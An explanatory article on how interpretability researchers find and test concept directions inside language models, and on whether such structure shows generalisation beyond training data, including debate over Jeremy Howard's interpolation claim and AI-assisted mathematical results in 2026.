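# Concept features inside language models as evidence of abstraction beyond the training data

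## How concepts are found inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well on an enormous body of writing. Interpretability researchers, who examine trained models from the inside, have found patterns in the models' internal numbers that track concepts such as "opposite" or "capital of", and sometimes the relations between concepts, even though nobody entered these concepts into the weights.

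It is less settled what these patterns are evidence of. A model might arrange opposites in a regular way internally because its training text often paired "hot" with "cold", and that arrangement might not help it with anything unfamiliar. The arrangement might also be part of how the model uses information in the prompt to handle new cases. Telling these possibilities apart depends on how researchers find such patterns and how easily similar ones arise by chance.

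### What happens to a prompt

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 in this model). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and whose hidden units are the model's neurons. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector at one position after layer *i* is

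r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give its prediction.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head weighs the earlier tokens and brings a mixture of information from them to the current position. Some heads together form an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. The circuit can continue a repeated sequence regardless of what its tokens mean.

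Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow". Its weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so it must identify the task, giving opposites, in its activations. This is called in-context learning, and the step of working out a task, rule or meaning from the prompt alone is called in-context inference.

### Finding a direction

A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which activations vary with the presence of a concept. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activation for sentences with the concept and subtract the average for sentences without it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and two sentences of praise gave (4, 3) and (6, 3) while two complaints gave (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 3) and (2, 1), and the difference, (3, 2), is the direction. A new sentence with activation (5,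 1) is scored by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 3×5 + 2×1 = 17. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 2), scores 14.5, which is lower, so the new sentence falls on the side of praise. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of numbers. The direction also reflects any other difference between the two sets of sentences, which is a weakness of this method. If the praise sentences were longer, the direction would partly measure length.

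A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe multiplies the activations by weights and adds the results, and training chooses the weights that best separate the labels. Its accuracy can depend heavily on which labels the researchers choose. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The activations did contain the state of the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

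Subtraction and probing both need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, each z is how strongly that feature fires, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the z values, so most of them end up at zero. The dictionary can contain far more features than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, with between 80 and 320 features firing at a time. Researchers use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more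 features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions.

There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model generates a description of each feature from passages where the feature fires. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire in other text. The feature's interpretability score measures how well these predictions match where it actually fires.

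All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Hierarchies and relations have their own geometry. The weak version has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because any failure can be attributed to a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim should name one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs, and specify whether it concerns how the model forms a representation or how it uses one.

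### Testing whether the model uses it

A probe is separate from the model, so its success shows only that the activation contains the information. Later layers may never use that information, or may use something else that correlates with it. Structure that an observer can decode but the model does not use for the task at hand is an inert representation.

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Poland is", replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from Warsaw to Paris, the saved activation contained information that the model uses to answer. A finer version replaces only the activation's components along a chosen set of directions, called a subspace.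 If the concept lay entirely in the first of two coordinates, researchers would replace the first coordinate of (5, 1) with that of (1, 2), giving (1, 1).

Ablation tests whether a model's behavior depends on a component or direction by removing it. Arora and colleagues mostly replace the removed value with its average over a dataset, because setting it to zero can push the network into states it never enters in normal operation. A small effect is hard to interpret, since another component may carry the same information.

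The opposite intervention, called steering, adds a direction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, and the model said to walk. When they held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum strength, the model said to walk across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with open autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. They could steer the model, but success depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Steering this strong shows that a direction can influence the output, but the model may rely on something else when it isn't being steered.

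Features that appear to represent the same concept can differ in their effect on a model's answer, as Anthropic researchers show in a test in their Transformer Circuits Thread. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" they show three features that all appear to be about blue, but only one changes the answer when suppressed. They collected ten such groups, each with three to five lookalikes and a single effective feature.

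### Comparing whole patterns

Researchers use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to study the arrangement of many concepts at once or to compare two models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. They run the same set of inputs through both models, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs within each model, and correlate the two lists of distances. The same method can compare two layers or two languages.

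Suppose the distances in one model are 1 between "cat" and "dog", 6 between "cat" and "car", and 7 between "dog" and "car", and the distances in the other model are 3, 10 and 12. Their order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. This is weak evidence, because three distances have only six possible orders. Fifty words would give stronger evidence, because they have 1,225 pairwise distances. The method ignores rotation, so it can find a shared arrangement even where no individual number in one model corresponds to a number in the other. However, it is a decoding method and does not show whether either model uses the arrangement. A high correlation may also come from a simpler property that affects both sets of distances, such as word length or frequency.

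### Controls

Suppose removing ten concept directions from a model lowers its accuracy on a task by a fifth. That result means little without measuring the loss from removing ten random directions, because any ten directions carry some information.

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with restricted versions. In these, they froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let the dictionary directions move only a short way from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted editing of the model's output. Because the results are so close, these scores cannot establish that the fully trained features are real. They also do not prove that those features are noise, because the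 directions that could move were not wholly random. At the limit the researchers set, a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a learned component 0.6 times its length.

In a second experiment, the same team tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

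Another control replaces the whole network with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scrambled the weights of Pythia models, a family of open models, and trained sparse autoencoders on the result. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the interpretability scores were close to those for the intact models. This may be partly because text already has a lot of sparse structure, which a random network passes along. However, features in the later layers of the intact models fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in the scrambled models still fired on only one or a few. This difference is more relevant to abstraction than the interpretability scores, though firing on many tokens is only a rough sign that a feature tracks a concept.

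Neither control detects a direction that tracks the phrasing of the test sentences. To check for this, researchers fit the direction on some wordings and test it on others. Results can change sharply with new test material. GloVe, an early system that gave each word a vector, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. Lee and colleagues recount that it solved less than 30% of a larger set. Sparse autoencoder features can fail in the same way when the format changes.

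### Features or neurons

These results have added to a dispute about which units to analyze. Interpretability researchers first studied single neurons, then moved away from them because many neurons fire on several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes that observation, called polysemanticity, from superposition, one possible explanation for it. Researchers proposed sparse autoencoders as a solution to polysemanticity. Critics cite the failed controls, and they also object that the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation always leaves an error that no feature explains, and that one concept can split across several features.

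Arora and colleagues renewed support for neurons as a unit of analysis by studying how models match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost fully for the model's choice of verb form. On this task, an explanation using neurons was as compact as one using autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together.

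In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. (A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's firing.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and concedes that the percentages depend on how "one thing" is defined.

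The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised MLP blocks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron firings in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, firing patterns simulated from the descriptions alone undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

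The sparsity figures come from that one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Having a short description of each neuron is less helpful when so many are needed for a single token.

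In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out concepts from a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Its effect on the output is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. But the two cases share only a name, so a neuron can have an easily understood effect without representing an abstract concept.

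*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in which directions that combine many neurons gave fuller and clearer explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata's essay attributes similar trouble with single neurons in another early image model to that model's architecture, so the AlexNet result may be weak evidence about current language models. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, MLP neurons could be interpreted one by one, while the residual stream would still have to be interpreted through directions.

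The difference may be smaller in practice than the argument suggests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text but about as good as trained methods at steering a model. It also points out that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has its own direction, and a claim that it stands for a concept needs the same interventions and controls as a claim about any other direction.

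## What it means to go beyond the training distribution

An intervention can show that a model uses a direction on the inputs researchers tested. Whether the model also uses it on unfamiliar inputs depends on what counts as unfamiliar, and the usual phrase, "outside the training distribution", can mean several things.

### Five kinds of novelty

The weakest kind of novelty is a text that does not occur in the training data. "The tortoise next door has eaten half of my tax return" probably qualifies, and so does much of what people type into a chatbot. If a model handles such sentences well, it is not just a lookup table, but this rules out few other explanations of its success.

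A test can also keep the content familiar and change how it is written. "?dnaloP fo latipac eht si tahW" is an ordinary question spelled backwards, and a model that answers "Warsaw" has to connect the unusual string to the usual concept. Other tests combine familiar parts in a new way, such as by asking for a dragon's insurance policy in the form of a sonnet.

A prompt can introduce a rule that exists nowhere else. For example, a user could define a # b as 2a − b and then ask for 5 # 3. The model learned multiplication and subtraction in training, but it can get the meaning of "#" only from the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt gives only worked cases, such as 5 # 3 = 7 and 6 # 1 = 11, and the model has to infer the rule.

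Finally, the subject may be absent from the training data, as with a programming language invented after the data was collected. The model then has to rely on any explanation in the prompt and on similarities to older languages.

An input can be new in one of these respects and familiar in the others. For example, a string of random symbols looks very strange, but if it repeats, an induction circuit can continue it the same way it continues ordinary repeated text. So saying that a model works or fails out of distribution means little without specifying how the input is new.

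### The geometric definition

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a definition with an exact boundary, the convex hull of the training data. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the triangle between them. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

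A point is outside as soon as it is more extreme than every training point along some direction. On a sheet of paper that is fairly hard to manage once there are many training points. With thousands of dimensions there are so many directions that almost every new point is the most extreme along one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

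2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion points. For d = 2,304, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, it is about 10³⁴³. Real activations don't fill a ball evenly, so the second figure is only an illustration. The dimension that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing the data.

The same thing happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues took an image classifier's 512-dimensional internal vectors and kept a random selection of the dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

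*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that this happens even when the test and training data come from the same distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius holds about 63% of the volume.

By this definition, a model extrapolates even when it classifies an ordinary handwritten digit. That doesn't refute people who say neural networks cannot extrapolate, because they have less ordinary cases in mind. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a model generalizes, and they call for better definitions.

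Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the claim that test images almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training images. The activations of a small image classifier have 128 dimensions but lie close to a curved surface with far fewer. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed them with a second network and found that 8 dimensions, or even 4, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull. The compression itself could create this appearance, since Balestriero and colleagues had shown that standard methods for drawing data in two dimensions make points look enclosed when none of them are. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression did at least keep the information the classifier needed.

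The more useful finding came from a 16-dimensional version, where about half of the test images lay inside the hull. Whether an image was inside or outside was a poor predictor of whether the classifier would be right. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, and accuracy fell as the distance grew. These were small networks that sorted digits and photographs into ten classes, so the result may not hold for a language model that picks up a rule from its prompt. Still, it suggests asking how far an input lies from the training data, which requires a way to measure distance for text.

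### Measuring novelty in text

The most common measure is perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token probability pᵢ, given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

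Text can have high perplexity without being novel. A random telephone number is hard to predict, although the web is full of telephone numbers. A prompt that introduces the "#" rule in plain English, by contrast, may have low perplexity even though the rule is new, because its wording is ordinary.

Researchers can also search the training text directly if the developer has published it. They usually count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A match proves that part of a test item was in the corpus, but a count of zero proves much less. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token runs, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most one in 31 billion of them. Most of the missing runs are gibberish, but many are sensible. The count also misses translations and paraphrases, so the same idea may be in the corpus in other words.

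Invented symbols give experimenters more control. If they assign meanings to made-up words at random, the training data can contain those assignments only by chance. The words still carry associations, because a tokenizer splits them into familiar fragments. The form of the task may also be familiar, since textbooks often introduce a symbol and then use it.

Another approach is to test a model on material produced after its training data ends. But developers don't always publish an exact cutoff date, and a new document can repeat old ideas. Some researchers avoid these problems by training models only on old text or by inventing whole alphabets.

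### From internal structure to new inputs

None of these measures shows what happens inside the model. The argument that concept directions are evidence of abstraction beyond the training data has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. A direction for "opposite" can illustrate these steps.

1. The direction tracks the concept. It should separate pairs of opposites from other pairs on words that researchers did not use to find it. It should also do much better than the same method applied to shuffled labels or to an untrained network.
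2. The direction is invariant. Researchers find it in one wording, language or format and test it in others without refitting it. Probes for truth often fail here when the wording changes.
3. The model uses the direction. Patching or removing it should change the answers in the way the concept predicts, and by more than the same treatment of random directions.
4. The use extends to new inputs. The model has to answer correctly on inputs that are new in a stated respect, and the same intervention, with the direction fixed beforehand, has to change those answers too.

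A model can pass any of these steps and fail the next. For example, it might use its "opposite" direction for common adjectives but handle invented words by copying whatever pattern the prompt contains. Passing the fourth step also doesn't establish the others. Correct answers on new inputs show a capability, but many internal processes could produce them.

Even all four together show only that a concept from training applies to new material. To show that a model worked out a new rule from its prompt, researchers must also check that the relevant structure is missing before the examples appear and changes when the examples change. For instance, if an experimenter redefines a # b as a plus twice b, the model's representation of "#" should change to match.

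### Howard's claim and the replies

Jeremy Howard would accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion. Howard co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai and created ULMFiT, an early language model that learned from Wikipedia before being adapted to other tasks. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview with Tim Scarfe from March 2026, Howard explains the idea behind ULMFiT. To continue a sentence about a bill that the US president vetoed in 1956, a model needs to represent presidents, as well as the more general concepts of leaders and groups of people. Learning to predict the next word well should therefore force a network to build a hierarchy of abstractions.

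Yet Howard says that models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution. Howard grants that they can combine what they have learned in so many ways that nobody knows where the limits are. But in research work, Howard sees them go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day, and thinks this happens when they leave their training data.

The interview gives a mathematical reason and an example. The reason is that a curve fitted to data becomes wildly inaccurate beyond the range of the data. A child who measures 110 cm at five and 140 cm at ten has grown 6 cm a year, and a straight line through those points predicts a height of 3.2 metres at forty. That line fails because growth stops, whereas a line fitted to the price of apples by weight may work far beyond the data because the price is proportional to the weight. So the analogy shows that extrapolation fails when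 a model has learned the wrong form, but not that language models always learn the wrong form. Examining a language model's internal structure is one way to find out whether it has.

The example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Anthropic had Claude write one in the programming language Rust. Howard calls this an interpolation between Rust code and LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit that was in the training data many times. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reportedly found that Claude's compiler shares a design choice with LLVM that he now considers a mistake and that no other compiler has. The shared mistake is good evidence that Claude copied that part of the compiler, but weaker evidence that it copied the rest.

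Critics reply that "inside the distribution" is now used so broadly that it can't predict when a model will fail. If a combination of features that never occurred together in any training document still counts as inside, it is hard to say what would count as outside. Saying after a failure that the model must have left its data explains the failure only if the same person could have predicted it. Defenders answer that a vague description can still refer to a real weakness. That is true, but testing the description requires one of the measures above.

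Some critics instead attribute the same failures to the model's lack of information about the task. If they are right, a longer and more exact prompt should often fix the failure. Howard's view gives less reason to expect that, at least when the extra text doesn't just turn the task into a familiar one.

Others see only a difference of degree. On this view, anything that isn't a lookup table applies what it has learned to new cases. Even changing the tense of a memorised sentence is a very small step beyond the data, and models have been taking longer steps over time. Bonnasse-Gahot found that accuracy fell gradually with distance from the training data, which is consistent with this view, although the networks were much simpler. But comparing the length of these steps requires a common scale, and the five kinds of novelty don't share one. For example, it isn't obvious whether a backwards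 question is further from the training data than a new arithmetic rule.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Howard also admitted knowing less about AI mathematics than about computing. Models had solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Based on what mathematicians had said, Howard described these solutions as "not sparks of insight" but combinations of very closely related things people had already worked out.

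AI models solved much harder problems in the following months. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials has a polynomial inverse. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, dates the problem to 1939 and reports that checking the counterexample was finished by the next morning. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the conjecture is false in every dimension above two. The same article describes AI models as strikingly good at combining ideas from different areas of mathematics in new ways.

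In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from an estimate. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from some trivial ones. Claude did raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line to 67.2%. Anthropic described this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that, even on a very optimistic view, these approaches would not lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

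Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations behind the proof language Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. In Alpöge's account, two ideas were already present in a simpler problem, Alpöge steered the work towards a similar situation for the full hypothesis, and Claude made a decisive proposal near the end.

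The new proof builds on Stepanov's older proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge singles this out as the line that will astonish other mathematicians.

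This doesn't fit the description Howard gave in March. Alpöge calls the two ideas quite different, and the proof draws on far more mathematics than he had expected. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature, so someone could still call it interpolation. But if interpolation includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being limited to interpolation no longer matters in mathematics. Howard's complaint about software design is a separate matter, because no program can check whether a design is good.

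The proof is still poor evidence about the mechanism that produced it. Alpöge steered the search, had little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude introduced, and relied on Claude for a timeline of the work, so the account of who thought of what is approximate. Search can also account for much of a result. In the August attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents do the vetting. An idea that survives so much filtering may come from an abstract grasp of the problem, a half-remembered paper, or persistence, and the finished proof would look the same in each case. Lean checks the proof's steps but doesn't record the activations that produced them.

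Outsiders also cannot easily trace what a model had to work from. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, used a method similar to one that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been using. Scientific American reported in September that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had denied to reporters that their work influenced the solution. Even a written paper may not help much. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled an old question in geometry. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it is poorly written.

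Researchers need access to a model's activations and some control over its training data to connect a result with the internal structure behind it. They have both when they study smaller open models on simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word.

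## Categories, hierarchies and relations as directions

Opposites are one of many relations that a model picks up from its training text. It also learns that dogs are mammals and that Paris is the capital of France, and much of this ordinary knowledge has a geometric form. The idea predates large language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that vectors trained only on which words appear near each other support arithmetic such as

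Paris − France + Spain ≈ Madrid

The vector from "France" to "Paris" is almost the same as the vector from "Spain" to "Madrid". Representing a relation as a single direction worked well for some relations and badly for others, and researchers argued for years about why.

### Categories and their parents

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each score is the dot product *l* · *g*, where *l* is the model's final vector for the prompt and *g* is the token's unembedding vector, which is part of the model's weights. A linear probe's score is calculated in the same way.

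The output depends only on the scores, so it doesn't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Stretching all of these vectors threefold along one axis and shrinking every final vector threefold along the same axis leaves every score unchanged. But the stretch turns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37° apart. Any claim that two concepts are perpendicular therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

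*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes choosing coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, going from "king" to "queen" changes the sex, going from "king" to "roi" changes the language, and a writer can make either change without the other. The resulting way of multiplying vectors is called the causal inner product. In practice, researchers estimate it by whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from each unembedding vector and rescales the results so that they vary equally in every direction.

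Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, use these coordinates to work out what a vector for "animal" must look like. Adding it to the final vector should make animal words more likely without changing which animal is likely. Adding α times a vector *v* multiplies the odds of "dog" over "parrot" by

exp(α *v* · (g_dog − g_parrot))

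The odds stay the same only if *v* has the same product with both words. So every animal word, including "cat" and "dog", must have the same product with the animal vector. Words for other things must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. This fixes the vector's length as well as its direction, so it makes sense to subtract one concept from another.

The same reasoning applies one level down. Making a text more about animals shouldn't favor mammals over birds, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. Park and colleagues prove that it must also be perpendicular to the offset from animal to mammal. Three dimensions are enough for an example:

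animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), dog = (2, 1, 1)

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus an offset of (0, 1, 0), and the dog vector adds a further offset of (0, 0, 1). Each offset is perpendicular to the vectors for the broader concepts, so adding it makes the concept more specific without changing the general part.

Language models represent sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish as the corners of a shape. According to the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, this shape is a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron, if the model can produce any division of probability among the categories. If the bird vector were a mixture of the other three, the model couldn't adjust the probability of birds independently.

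Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They used 593 noun categories that each had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for the category's remaining words and 0 for random words. The average scores were close to these predictions, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words.

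The perpendicular offsets are harder to interpret. Two posts on LessWrong, a forum that publishes a lot of AI safety research, argue that they are mostly an artifact. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports the same perpendicularity almost everywhere, even where it makes no sense. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* attributes this to the whitening step, which makes almost everything nearly perpendicular.

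Overlapping word lists can have the same effect. If "dog", "cat", "parrot" and "eagle" each have their own axis, their vectors contain no information about animals. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the two mammals is (½, ½, 0, 0). The animal average has a dot product of ¼ with both the mammal average and itself, so it is exactly perpendicular to the difference between the two averages.

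Park replied by splitting the data so that the vectors of related categories were estimated from different words. The perpendicular offsets then disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, which is a good answer to the objection about overlap. The simplex is weaker evidence, because four points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron. It would be stronger evidence if the words of each category clustered at its corner.

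Unembedding vectors belong to the end of the network, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar geometry averaged over layers. The cosine similarity between child and parent concepts was about 0.72, and the similarity between a child's offset (its vector minus the parent's) and the parent was about 0. These values imply that the offset is nearly as long as the parent vector. The offsets of siblings had a similarity of about −0.30, so they point somewhat away from each other.

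Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the hierarchy by how often words appear together, without assuming a special mechanism for hierarchies. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, as "tree" does with "plant" more than with "organism". In their fitted curve, this association falls by about 71% with each step through the hierarchy. They prove that word vectors built from such counts must separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small example, one direction splits plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, an early system that only produces word vectors, and in Gemma 2B.

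Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, raises a different objection, that Park and colleagues define a category by listing its members. Xiong instead treats a concept as the region where several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, all pass a threshold. Attributes could help classify a new bird that is missing from a list of known ones.

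### Relations as linear maps

"Dog" and "mammal" differ by an offset, but a relation such as "capital of" has to lead from each country to a different city. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied this mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. About halfway through the network, the activation for "Miles Davis" contains many facts about him, including his instrument and his birthplace. The relation in the prompt determines which fact the model needs. They approximated this step with

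*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the subject's activation at a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector, which the model converts into its answer. *W* is a square grid of numbers, *b* is a constant vector and β is a scaling factor. Word-vector arithmetic is the special case that only adds *b* to *s*, and it matched the model much less well than the full formula.

GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, so *W* has almost 17 million entries, too many for ordinary curve fitting to determine from a few facts. Hernandez and colleagues instead measured how small changes to *s* change *o* inside the model, and averaged the result over eight examples of the relation.

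They then tried the maps on other subjects. For 48% of 47 relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It failed badly for some others, such as company CEOs, where GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies but no linear method agreed with it more than 6% of the time. To test whether the model uses the structure, they ran the map in reverse to calculate what change to the activation for "Miles Davis" should make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". On selected relations, such edits worked about as well as substituting the activation for a guitarist.

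Some of the failures may come from the method. Hernandez and colleagues did not find a linear map from the subject to the answer's vector in the vocabulary, but *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found one in the middle and late layers, using more examples per relation and testing on subjects not used to fit the map.

Hernandez and colleagues had GPT-J read a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was the true one 2% of the time. When they applied the relation map to the subject's activation, the true answer came first 54% of the time. The map therefore often recovers what the model stored in training even when the prompt contradicts it, which makes it poor evidence of inference from the prompt.

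### From single facts to whole hierarchies

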